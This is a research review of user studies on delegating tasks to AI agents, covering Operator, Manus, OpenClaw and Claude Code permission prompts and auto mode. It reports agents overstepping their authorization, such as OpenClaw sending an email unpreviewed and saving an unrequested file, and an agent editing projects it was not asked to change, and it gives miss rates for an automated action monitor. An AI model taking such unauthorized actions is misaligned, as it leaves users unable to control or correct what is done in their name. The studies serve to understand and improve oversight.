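People who delegate differ in how much discretion they want to give, and their instructions rarely show it. "Book me the 7 a.m. flight" could mean that flight or nothing, or any early flight at a decent price. An agent that knows the preference still needs to know how firmly the person holds it. Asking about that directly may be more useful than asking for a longer list of preferences, because the answer would also apply to situations that neither of them had thought of.

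The medical results are only weak evidence of how much leeway people would give software. Someone who lets a daughter overrule their written wishes may do so because they trust her, not because they don't care about the outcome. The same person might want an AI agent to follow instructions exactly.

### What an agent lacks, and where it could do better

A new secretary already knows a lot about how people behave, including that a message from the boss's spouse is different from one from a supplier. Language models have learned much of this from text, so the gap between human assistants and software agents is smaller than it was when Milewski and Lewis wrote. Even among people, these norms are an imperfect safeguard. One EmailValet assistant felt that reading clients' family emails invaded the clients' privacy, but kept doing it because it was part of the job.

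Human assistants also have something to lose, since they may be fired or get a bad reference if they overstep. The law has its own test of whether a human agent had authority to act. People seem to rely on this accountability when they decide whom to trust. Respondents to Kokkalis and colleagues' survey wanted to vet a remote assistant themselves or speak to them personally, and one wanted liability insurance against a rogue assistant. An AI agent has no career to protect. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but is not present when the agent decides whether to answer a particular email.

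An agent can also work faster than a human assistant, which leaves the user much less chance of catching a misreading early. The EmailValet assistants processed about three messages a minute, so a student who checked after ten minutes would have found about thirty messages processed. An agent could have gone through the whole mailbox by then.

An agent also has advantages over a human assistant. The assistants whom Muller and Gruen interviewed struggled to keep track of what their managers had already read or answered, and some managers forgot to copy them in. Software can record every action automatically and show it beside the relevant message, as EmailValet did for its human assistants. The students rarely looked at these records, which Kokkalis and colleagues compare to a security blanket, but a record is still available when something goes wrong. An agent can also prepare fifty replies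 and hold them all for approval, and no assistant is offended if the principal throws them away, as Siegler did.

An agent's other advantage is that it could learn about its principal quickly. The EmailValet assistants lacked context partly because they could see only recent messages, while an agent with access to ten years of mail could identify the principal's family, colleagues and landlord in minutes. But people who were willing to share part of their inbox objected to this. They saw no need for an assistant to read old mail, and one worried that it might contain things they had forgotten. A human secretary picks up the same knowledge slowly, with the manager present. An agent that reads the archive in order to respect its principal's limits may violate one of those limits by reading it.

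## Operator and Manus: what new users expected an agent to do

People who hire a human assistant have a rough idea of what assistants do, but first-time users of an AI agent may have very little idea of what it does, and their expectations affect what they think to tell it. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) looked at how companies advertise agents and then watched 31 newcomers try two of them, OpenAI's Operator and its rival Manus.

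New users learn little from advertising about what to expect from an agent. For *Why Johnny can't use agents* (2026), Shome and colleagues collected 102 consumer products that companies marketed as agents and sorted them by advertised use. Their project page lists 87 products for "insight", which research and recommend things, 33 for "creation", which make things like slide decks and websites, and 31 for "orchestration", which operate other software for the user. Many products fall into more than one category. The collection includes Spotify's AI DJ, which picks songs. Fewer than a third of the products were advertised as operating other software, so someone who knew agents only from advertisements could easily expect one to give advice and be surprised when it acted.

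### Thirty-one first attempts

During an hour-long video call, each participant thought aloud while working on two tasks for up to 20 minutes each. Shome and colleagues drew the tasks from a set of three: plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, or decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Both agents could control a web browser while the user watched, and the user could take over.

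Participants mostly managed the tasks, which Shome and colleagues had picked partly because they were easy. People did best on the holiday and worst on the budget, but the paper gives no success rates. It does give average scores on a standard usability questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 100:

| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday planning | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Budgeting | 84.2 | 71.2 |
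| Slide making | 69.8 | 90.6 |

These scores are a poor guide to whether people got what they wanted. Manus's highest score was for slides. Participants were told to make a deck they would be willing to present, but almost none of them were ready to present the result. They complained about crowded text and poor images. Shome and colleagues also suspect that novelty made people rate the agents generously, since nobody in the study had used one before.

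Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one technical failure. Operator often froze without an error message, and some users blamed their own computer or prompt. OpenAI has since integrated Operator into ChatGPT. Today's agents probably freeze less, but the participants' uncertainty about what to tell an agent may well persist.

### Guessing what the agent could do

Participants did not know how much to put in the first message. Some split the job into steps and typed only the first, expecting to continue from there, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote long prompts to keep the agent from going astray. One man said you had to "make sure that your initial prompt is perfect." He had also assumed he would need to supply the source material for his slides, and was delighted when the agent did the research itself.

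A short request is therefore hard to interpret. Someone who asks an agent to "find flights to Lisbon" may want only that, or may want help planning a whole holiday but think agents need step-by-step instructions. The user has authorized the same thing in both cases, even though the intent is quite different.

Users were also surprised by how the agents worked. When Operator made slides, it repeatedly asked people to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides. Some had expected it to build the slides within Operator, and thought it was telling them to make the slides themselves. "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me," one woman said. Another participant did not want to give an agent his Google account details. Users who don't know that a task involves an account can hardly have authorized the agent to use it, even if the task can't be done any other way.

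People differed in how much they wanted to see while the agents worked. Some ignored the progress logs and waited for the result. Others loved reading them, though the important steps went by too fast among entries such as "clicking element". A third group found the stream of text exhausting. People also differed in how much of the work they wanted to do themselves, but the agents tended to act as if they wanted to do very little. Several participants wished for a way to pause or stop the agent, and some hesitated to send Manus a new instruction while it was working, in case this derailed it. So when a user watches an agent work and doesn't object, that is weak evidence of approval, because they may not understand what is happening or know that they can interrupt.

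### Waiting to be asked

Shome and colleagues concluded that agents presumed trust before they had earned it. For example, a man planning a holiday complained that the agent never asked whether he wanted one bed or two, or a room overlooking the pool, and he trusted it less because it hadn't.

The woman who objected to signing in also complained about her slides. She said they covered perhaps 70 to 80% of what she expected, and added, "I was waiting for it to ask me for some more information." The paper treats this as a sign that agents don't recognize the limits of what they know, while the project page lists it under presumed trust. Both readings are reasonable. Her two complaints are consistent, because she was happy to answer questions about what the slides should contain but did not expect the agent to give her chores such as signing in.

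Other participants had preferences they had not put into words. One experienced traveller received beginner's tips about currency and smiling in public, and suggested that the agent should have asked whether this was her first trip and whether she was going with family. Many people wanted to choose their own flights because their choice depended on a combination of air miles, stops and departure times that was hard to explain in a prompt. They had thought about the flights, probably more than about any other part of the trip.

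Another woman said that some information is so obvious to a person that the agent "doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it", and the gap shows up only later. The man who wanted a say about the beds may have left his preference unstated for this reason. Or he may have formed it only when the agent skipped the question, as Siegler's objection to drafted replies may have formed with the first draft.

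The study can't separate those possibilities, because participants didn't write down their preferences before starting. The interviewer also occasionally asked them what they expected to happen next, which may have made them more aware of questions the agent had not asked. Shome and colleagues don't report how many people wanted more questions. But participants were reacting to real agents doing real work, and their complaints are specific enough to take seriously.

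### Springfield and the final click

For *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Cheng, Liang and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, first reviewed nine agents and interviewed eight practitioners to map the choices that designers face. They then had 20 Apple employees type commands to a simulated browser agent. A researcher operated it from another room, which let the team create ambiguities and mistakes on purpose. Half the participants used a holiday rental site and half used Apple's online shop.

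One command was to look for a trip to Springfield, and the site offered several Springfields. Another was to learn about Apple TV, which could mean more than one product. Some participants wanted the agent to work out the answer from their location, calendar or past choices, as a personal assistant would. Others wanted it to stop and ask. One feared that the agent would lead them to the wrong product and they would never know there had been a choice. Another thought a guess was fine as long as the options did not lead to very different results. That answer seems the most useful for a developer because it depends on how much a wrong guess would matter and not just on how vague the request was, though the agent still has to know which differences the user cares about.

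Participants agreed much more about irreversible steps, such as a purchase they couldn't cancel. They consistently wanted the agent to get explicit permission first. Not all of them wanted to be involved earlier. One was happy for the agent to log in and add a payment method without reporting anything, provided it stopped just before the final click. Another thought people would eventually let an agent pay for a pizza, but would hesitate over larger sums.

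In one task, participants asked for guidance about a warranty, and the agent began contacting customer service. One person found this "a bit scary" and said the agent should have mentioned that a specialist was available and asked whether now was a good time. The request didn't specify where the guidance should come from, and the agent's action revealed this participant's unstated limit about talking to a stranger.

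Cheng and colleagues also asked participants what features they would like, so their findings mix reactions to what happened on screen with ideas for hypothetical products. The remark about pizza is one of these ideas. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many participants held each view. The participants were technology workers answering a colleague's questions, and half of them were using their employer's own shop. The researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced the answers.

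### Instructions and answers without an agent

Two other studies asked people about delegation without running any agent. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 16 professionals at their own institution, Google DeepMind, choose a project that would take a few months. The participants had a lot of experience with AI tools. Each spent 20 minutes writing a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI system, in varying order.

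The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the human. All 16 people specified the AI's output in detail, eight told it which sources to use, and seven set conditions for checking in. One woman told the AI to get her approval of its search criteria before starting a literature review. Participants feared that an AI would "steamroll" ahead on a bad assumption, but trusted a colleague to work out what they had left unsaid. A man planning a home renovation listed the city offices the AI should consult, but said he wouldn't hire a person who didn't know to go to the planning department.

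Like the people in Gruen and colleagues' study who pretended that their helper was a computer, these professionals spelled out the steps, but for far more capable software. So experts, at least, don't necessarily assume that an AI given a goal understands the limits a human would. The long briefs also show that people can think of many requirements in advance if they have 20 minutes and a reason to worry, though most people with a messy inbox have neither. Even these experts said they often didn't know clearly what they wanted at the start of a project and hoped an AI would help them find out.

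Petridis and colleagues suggest three ways for an agent to do that, using a literature review as their example:

- **Rough drafts:** The agent produces a list of themes or one finished paragraph, so that the user can react to the direction or the tone before the agent does the rest.
- **Test runs:** The agent carries out the whole job on a handful of papers. This might reveal that it can't open an important database, or that it skips a step the user cares about.
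- **Check-ins:** The agent and the user agree beforehand which milestones and uncertainties justify an interruption. If the agent can't tell whether unpublished papers belong in the review, it could prepare a version with them and a version without them while it waits.

All of these let people recognize what they want instead of describing it from scratch, which would have helped the participants who disliked their finished slides. Petridis and colleagues have not tested these methods, though. Rough drafts and test runs also work better for documents than for actions such as sending a resignation letter, which an agent can't try out first.

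*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person judged nine of 45 tasks, one chosen at random from each of nine areas of life. When asked how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, respondents chose "the entire amount" 15% of the time, "none" 16% of the time, and something in between the rest of the time. They were most keen to delegate travel and communication and least keen to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers were "none".

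Respondents wanted the AI to do more if they trusted it more or had already used AI for the task, and less if they worried that automation would make life less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no measurable difference once Wheeler and colleagues had controlled for the other factors. The survey did not present any particular use of personal data, so this result does not show that people would accept any use of theirs.

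### Approval that people rarely mention in advance

Wheeler and colleagues also asked everyone who wanted some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. Of the 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% described help or collaboration, 48.0% described the AI carrying out the task itself, and some described both. Only 8.8% explicitly mentioned keeping a right to review, approve or override what the AI did. One of these respondents wanted the AI to find appointment times but get approval before confirming any.

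The paper describes a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. The 8.8% figure is weak evidence that people want the final say, but it also doesn't show that the other respondents would let an AI act without approval. The question did not mention approval, and many of the tasks, such as finding a recipe, have no step that needs it.

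Cheng and colleagues' participants, by contrast, insisted on approval when they watched an agent about to make a payment. The two groups differed in many ways, and a researcher was prompting one of them, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the most likely explanation is that most people don't think about approval until they can picture the step that needs it. If so, developers should not assume that users who don't mention approval in a prompt have authorized the agent to go ahead.

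Together, the four studies suggest that people who delegate an open-ended task have usually thought about the goal and some features of a good result, although they may be unable to describe those features until they see a bad one. Some expect the agent to ask about personal preferences that would change the result, such as who is travelling, while others would rather it made a sensible guess. They more consistently expect it to check with them before it spends their money irreversibly or contacts someone for them. There is weaker evidence about how they would feel if the agent skipped that check and the result was good, for example if it sent a decent email that they never saw.

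## The OpenClaw email study: regret over work done well

For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 students use OpenClaw to email a professor, and the agent sent the message without showing it to them first. Most students rated the email adequate or good. But when asked in a survey what was most confusing or risky about the task, all 20 mentioned the missing confirmation step. The researchers call this delegation regret, meaning displeasure that an agent acted without authorization even though the result was good. The term may not fit this case, though, because the task was to draft and send the email.

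### Five tasks on a study computer

The students were all computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech who had used ChatGPT but never OpenClaw or a similar agent. In a session of about 45 minutes, each student worked through five tasks on the researchers' computer, which held invented documents and a test email account. The tasks differed in how private the material was, how much a mistake would matter and whether anyone could undo it.

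After each task, the students gave seven ratings from 1 to 5. These covered how successful, useful and transparent the agent had been, how much they trusted it, how much supervision it needed, whether they wanted it to ask before acting, and whether they wanted to check the result by hand. Three of the averages matter most here:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
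| Find a tuition deadline among mixed files | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The submission check had the highest stakes, since handing in the wrong version could lose a student marks. Yet students trusted the agent more with it than with the email, and were much less keen for the agent to ask for approval first, which suggests that high stakes alone weren't enough to make them cautious. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two ratings, gave a p-value of 0.005 for trust and less than 0.001 for approval, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

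The students' wish to approve was significantly stronger for the email than for each of the other four tasks. They also trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule. Even for the email, trust was around the middle of the scale, so they still had some trust in the agent.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students were cautious because nobody could take the email back and another person would read it. They also list the submission check as irreversible, which is odd because the agent only identified the right file and looked for missing materials. The students would still have handed in the work themselves. The study therefore compares an action with advice, and an agent that gives advice has little to ask permission for. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways, and they claim only that high stakes alone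 don't produce the reaction they saw. The ratings support that claim.

To separate irreversibility from visibility, a study would need tasks that have only one of the two. For example, permanently deleting the user's own file is irreversible, but nobody else sees it, while a calendar invitation goes to other people, but the user can withdraw it.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about their agents' permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 69.2% said they were less likely to allow an agent to delete files than to grant other requests. This suggests that irreversibility matters even when nobody else sees the action, though the answers are self-reported. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, describes a user who rarely interfered with her companion's diaries but stepped in as soon as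 it disclosed her occupation in a public forum. She could presumably have had the post removed, so visibility may matter separately from irreversibility, and a rule for when an agent should ask would have to weigh both. But this case is a poor test because it also involved her privacy.

### Regret, distrust and surprise

The email task doesn't seem to have lowered participants' trust in the agent, as a mistake might have by leading them to expect more mistakes. It was the second of five tasks, and trust was highest in the third, comparing internship offers. One student wrote that it was risky to have the email sent unchecked, "but it did a good job with the information provided."

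However, the email also had the lowest success rating. It may have been weaker work than the others, in which case some of the displeasure was disappointment with its quality. Or students may have marked it down because the agent sent it without asking. The paper doesn't report whether the students who were happiest with the email wanted approval as much as the rest. Some of them must have, because the average rating for wanting approval was 4.65, which means at least 13 of the 20 students gave it the top score.

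None of the seven ratings measured regret directly, and someone can want an agent to ask next time without regretting what it did. The survey question also prompted students to name a risk, and 15 of the 20 had said before the session that they were worried about security and unintended actions. The unanimous answer shows that the missing confirmation was the first risk that came to mind, but not that all 20 were upset.

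Pochampally and colleagues also distinguish delegation regret from automation surprise, a term from research on aircraft cockpits. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use it for cases where the automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. For example, the aircraft may fly through its target altitude without levelling off. Pilots describing such incidents asked questions like "What is it doing now?" Surprises are most likely when the system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the crew does not fully understand it, and it gives little feedback.

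Delegation regret is, in principle, clearly distinct from a pilot's surprise. A surprised pilot doesn't understand what the machine is doing, so a good explanation should resolve the surprise. It should not resolve delegation regret, because the person already understands what the agent did and wishes it had asked first.

The study's other main example looks more like surprise. When the students asked for a schedule, the agent also saved it as a file in their folder without telling them, which surprised eight of the 20. One complained that OpenClaw had "failed to mention" the extra file. All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions seem to apply, and Pochampally and colleagues attribute the discomfort to the lack of disclosure, not to the file. A one-line notice might have satisfied most of the eight, even though this was the clearer case of an agent doing something nobody had requested. The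 students objected most to the email, which they had been told to have the agent send.

Still, people might understandably mind not making a decision themselves, even if it turned out well. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured this in a laboratory game. A principal could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand both choices to another person. Principals stated the minimum effort they would require from the other person to hand over the decision. At that level, keeping the decision and giving it up should have been equally attractive.

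Each option amounted to a gamble with specific odds and payouts, so the researchers later asked the principals to value the same gambles without mentioning who had made the decision. On average, the principals valued the gambles from delegating the decision 16.7% more highly than those from keeping it, so they had been willing to give up money to stay in charge.

The email study can't show whether something similar happened, because a preview also has practical uses, such as catching a mistake. A version of the same method could measure how much money people would give up for a preview. After seeing how rarely a preview improves the email, people could choose between a larger payment without one and a smaller payment with one.

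Regret over a good result would be hard to find in public records of AI failures. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 incidents from two public databases and excluded cases in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm. That was reasonable for a study of failures, but a developer who relied on incident records would learn almost nothing about good emails that users had wanted to see before they were sent.

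### What "send it" authorized

One student's comment began "Even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written". The comment then said that a guardrail should stop the agent from sending anything until a person had reviewed it, because the student might have wanted to add or leave out some context.

On one reading, the instruction authorized the agent to send the email, and the students changed their minds when they saw it go. In that case the agent did not overreach, and the students' reaction would be closer to regretting their own instruction than to delegation regret in the strict sense. On the other reading, "send it" meant "send it once I have seen it". The agent then overreached even though it followed the words, because it ignored a condition that the students thought too obvious to mention.

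The students' comments fit the first reading slightly better. The student who wanted a guardrail did not claim to have meant anything other than "send it", and people add guardrails partly to protect themselves from their own mistakes. The student who praised the email thought it might be risky "to ask" OpenClaw to send it unchecked, which criticizes the request as much as the agent.

Ordinary office practice supports the second reading. The managers whom Gruen and colleagues observed checked the letters their assistants had drafted. Busy people sometimes had "dictated but not read" added to letters they hadn't checked, which would have been pointless unless readers assumed that senders normally did check. People also can't easily agree to the wording of an email before it is written. But some assistants in Muller and Gruen's study evidently answered invitations before the manager had seen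 a reply, so the condition is not universal, even among people who work closely together.

All 20 students raised the issue, which would be expected if they shared a convention about drafts, but also if each realized only at that moment what it was like to have an email go out unseen. The paper doesn't report what each student typed. Some may have asked only for a draft, in which case the agent clearly overstepped.

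OpenClaw's developers have adopted both readings at different times. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* contains default instructions for the agent. The current version lets the agent freely do anything the user asked for, including sending emails on their behalf, and requires it to ask first only about public or outbound actions the user did not request. An older version listed sending emails under "Ask first", along with anything else that leaves the machine. Pochampally and colleagues don't report which instructions their agent was following.

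An experiment could tell the two readings apart by asking half the participants what they expect to happen next, after they type the instruction but before the agent acts on it. Those who expected to see a draft had the condition in mind from the start, while those who expected the agent to send the email straight away, and objected when it did, had changed their minds. The other half would not be asked, so that the researchers could check whether the question itself had made people think of a preview.

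The researchers could also have some participants write "send it without showing me". If the second reading is right, those words cancel the unstated condition, so complaints that the agent had disobeyed should mostly disappear. If people objected just as often, they would be objecting to seeing the email sent, regardless of their instructions.

A third approach is to show the instruction to outsiders who don't know how the email turned out, and ask whether an assistant who sent it immediately would have done as told. This would test what the instruction implies to other people. Looking at the students' next instruction would be less useful, because anyone who disliked the first experience would probably add "show me first", whether they had changed their mind or had learned that this agent had to be told.

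A developer can leave the dispute unsettled for a new user's first email, because a preview takes a few seconds and is acceptable on either reading. The dispute matters more after an email has caused trouble and someone has to decide whether the agent or the instruction was at fault. It also matters after the user has approved fifty similar emails. On the first reading, an agent told to send them could have stopped asking long ago, while on the second it would need some sign that the user no longer wanted to preview them.

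### How many people would want the pause

After the session, 15 of the 20 students wanted better previews before the agent acted, and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. But people can be wrong about what they want. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people who handle email at work pairs of imagined emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help draft. Participants later ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it did not predict their choices at all. They mostly chose the emails that would take more effort to write. The finding comes from only 16 imagined emails, so it may not apply widely, but it is a good reason to observe whether people open, edit or ignore previews instead of relying on what they say.

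A preview can also make the result worse. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play trading games in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each game. 44% preferred an advisor that made suggestions, while 19% preferred a delegate that acted for them. But only access to the delegate significantly raised groups' earnings compared with playing without AI, because people often changed or ignored the advisor's good suggestions. Unlike a trading game, an email to a professor has no score. The student may know something about the professor that isn't available to the agent, and changes that look pointless to an outsider may be the reason for having a preview.

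The students were also reacting partly to the design of one product. Pochampally and colleagues point out that their version of OpenClaw sent emails and saved files without presenting them for approval. This was common when agents were newer. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically ran a task from start to finish and let users inspect only the final result. But Google, for example, now designs Gemini Agent to ask before it sends a message. Students who had used an agent like that might have objected even more strongly, because they would have had reason to expect OpenClaw to ask first.

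All the students also did the tasks in the same order, so the email may have stood out partly because it was the first time they saw the agent do something outside the computer. Pochampally and colleagues argue that the study probably understates the reaction, because the students knew the email was going to a test account and objected anyway. They also expect less technical users to be at least as cautious. Both are reasonable guesses, but computer science students may be unusually alert to what software can do without permission, and asking for safeguards is easy in a 45-minute study. Someone with forty real emails to answer might want those safeguards less after previewing ten of them.

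Another participant in *A Life of Its Own* regarded her AI companion's letters to real people as private, and she set up an email channel for it partly so that she would not have to read them.

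## Claude Code: what approvals reveal about intent

Programmers who use coding agents already preview one action after another, often for hours. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits a software project's files and runs shell commands, typed instructions that can do anything from listing a folder to erasing it. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before most edits and commands. This mode was the default until August 2026, so Anthropic has seen how many people respond to these prompts.

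Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March the figure was 93%, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The share of prompts rejected therefore more than halved in five months. Anthropic does not explain the change. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed fewer things worth rejecting.

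The same users are much more likely to say no when Claude shows them a plan. In plan mode, Claude explores the project and writes a plan, and normally can't edit the code until the user approves it. Users reject 39% of these plans.

### Why 97% is hard to interpret

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex, but concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If only 3% of requests deserved a refusal, someone who read and correctly judged every prompt would also approve 97%.

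Harmful requests may well be that rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The sample did not come from Claude Code, but about half of the actions were software engineering. A reversible action can still be unwanted, so the share of requests that users would refuse on reflection could be higher.

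Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. They can write an allow-rule, a standing rule that lets a kind of command run without asking, or they can bypass prompts altogether. Anthropic's August announcement gives these figures, with the ones on allow-rules dating from June 2026:

| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
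| Allowed every shell command | 5% |
| Allowed any program in a language such as Python | 43% |
| Ever bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Started with prompts bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

A Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger, so a rule that lets Claude run any Python program is nearly as broad as one that allows everything. A user who writes this rule may only want to stop approving the same test program every few minutes. The rule allows far more than the user probably had in mind.

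These rules make the 97% approval rate slightly more worrying. They remove many of the most routine requests, so the remaining prompts should contain more to object to, and the people who still see them should be more cautious. But no approval rate can show whether people read the prompts. Testing that requires inserting a request that a careful reader would refuse, as Vance and colleagues did with their students' phones.

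### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic ran such a test to support its plan to replace most permission prompts with "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behavior mattered. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

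Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Both allowed the remaining 110.

Testers also did worse later in their sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the habituation that researchers found on phones. But Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized for each tester. If hasty testers got through more prompts, they would make up more of the group that saw the command late, which would explain part of the decline.

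Fatigue during the session can explain only a small part of the failure, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Some testers may have arrived with the habit of clicking through prompts. Others may have read the command without recognizing the danger. The testers had no list of requests to refuse, unlike the students in the phone experiment.

Some testers may also have understood the command but not cared, since the project belonged to somebody else and a test environment is a reasonable place to let an agent break things. Of the programmers who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who thought this way made a considered decision, but the experiment counted it as a miss. The vendor could have separated these explanations by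 asking each tester, right after the click, what the command would have done and whether they would have allowed it on their own machine.

So people probably catch dangerous commands in their own work more than 13.6% of the time, but the true rate would have to be far higher for permission prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

The 89% counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment, but in March it had reported a rate of 0.4% for its own employees' work, so auto mode did not get its score by blocking everything. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous ones.

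Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was roughly as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database, or worse. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

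These percentages don't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong, because the sample didn't include any. Users also chose which mode to work in. If they keep manual approval for their riskiest projects, those sessions would contain more harm regardless of who reviewed them. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment, but it does show that manual approval failed to prevent some serious harm in real work.

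Anthropic had an interest in this outcome because fewer prompts make its product more pleasant to use and let it work for longer. According to its documentation, the company has since made auto mode the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What programmers say about their own approvals

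Salerno and colleagues were not studying their own product, but they relied on self-reports. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the findings to design a survey. Of the 115 respondents, 107 went on to the questions about permission requests.

Interviewees were more likely than survey respondents to report gaps in their understanding of agents. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agent did, 24.3% said they partly understood it, and 0.9% said they didn't understand it. Almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me."

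These were mostly different people, and Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of percentages directly. But the survey's other answers also give reason to question the 73%, since 62.6% of respondents sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Many people probably ticked "full" because they felt they understood the results. Interviewees have a chance to notice what they don't know when an interviewer keeps asking where the data goes or how the agent decides when to request permission.

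How carefully people say they read permission prompts also depends on how they are asked. When asked how they handled permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. Some checked only one part, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). Yet 70.1% of the same group said elsewhere in the survey that they paid close attention to permissions. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked similar, and "after that, I stopped caring."

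The survey also asked what people would never let an agent do:

- access sensitive data (61.7%)
- access email or other personal information (58.9%)
- use root or sudo access, which gives control over the whole computer (56.1%)
- delete files (23.4%)

Taken literally, the second answer would rule out email agents for more than half of these people. They were presumably thinking of coding agents, which seldom need to read anyone's mail, and some might answer differently about an agent meant to sort email. The list also partly conflicts with another answer, because 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. A file full of passwords is sensitive even if the agent only reads it. The same request can therefore be both read-only and sensitive, and a rule based on either label alone would get some people's wishes wrong.

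A limit of this kind protects people only if they notice when a request crosses it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Developers were most careful with requests to read secrets and other sensitive files, but 21% said they often approved even these without looking closely. For internet access and connected tools, the figure was 36%. Overall, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action this way.

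Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar or low-risk action this way can be reasonable. They also had to discard many suspicious responses, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, it is hard to blame unread prompts on careless users when people who review code closely may not inspect the commands their agent runs.

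People cared about what an action was for as well as what it could damage. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67.3% were less willing to grant a request that did not fit the task they had given the agent. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change a single project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee had not authorized.

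Wu and colleagues found a similar concern when they asked why developers stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, so this does not show that developers care less about them. But the figures suggest that a system that checks only for dangerous actions would miss much of what these users object to.

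### Why a plan may get a closer look

Some of the gap between 39% and 3% would appear even if people read plans and prompts equally well, so not all of it is evidence that they read plans and ignore prompts.

A plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it over any one of them. Suppose a user objects to 3% of choices, whether they appear in a plan or a prompt. If a plan contains 16 independent choices, the chance that the user accepts them all is 0.97^16, or about 61%. The user would then reject about 39% of plans but 3% of prompts, while paying the same attention to both. Real choices are not independent, and nobody has counted how many a typical plan contains, but the calculation shows that a higher rejection rate for plans is, by itself, weak evidence that users read them more closely.

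Users may also reject a plan they mostly like, just to add a detail. The only "no" that Anthropic's documentation lists for the plan dialog is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell Claude what to change. If Anthropic counts every version, someone who asks for two revisions and approves the third version has rejected two thirds of the plans they saw. And many people see plans because they switched to plan mode themselves, so they had already decided to review one.

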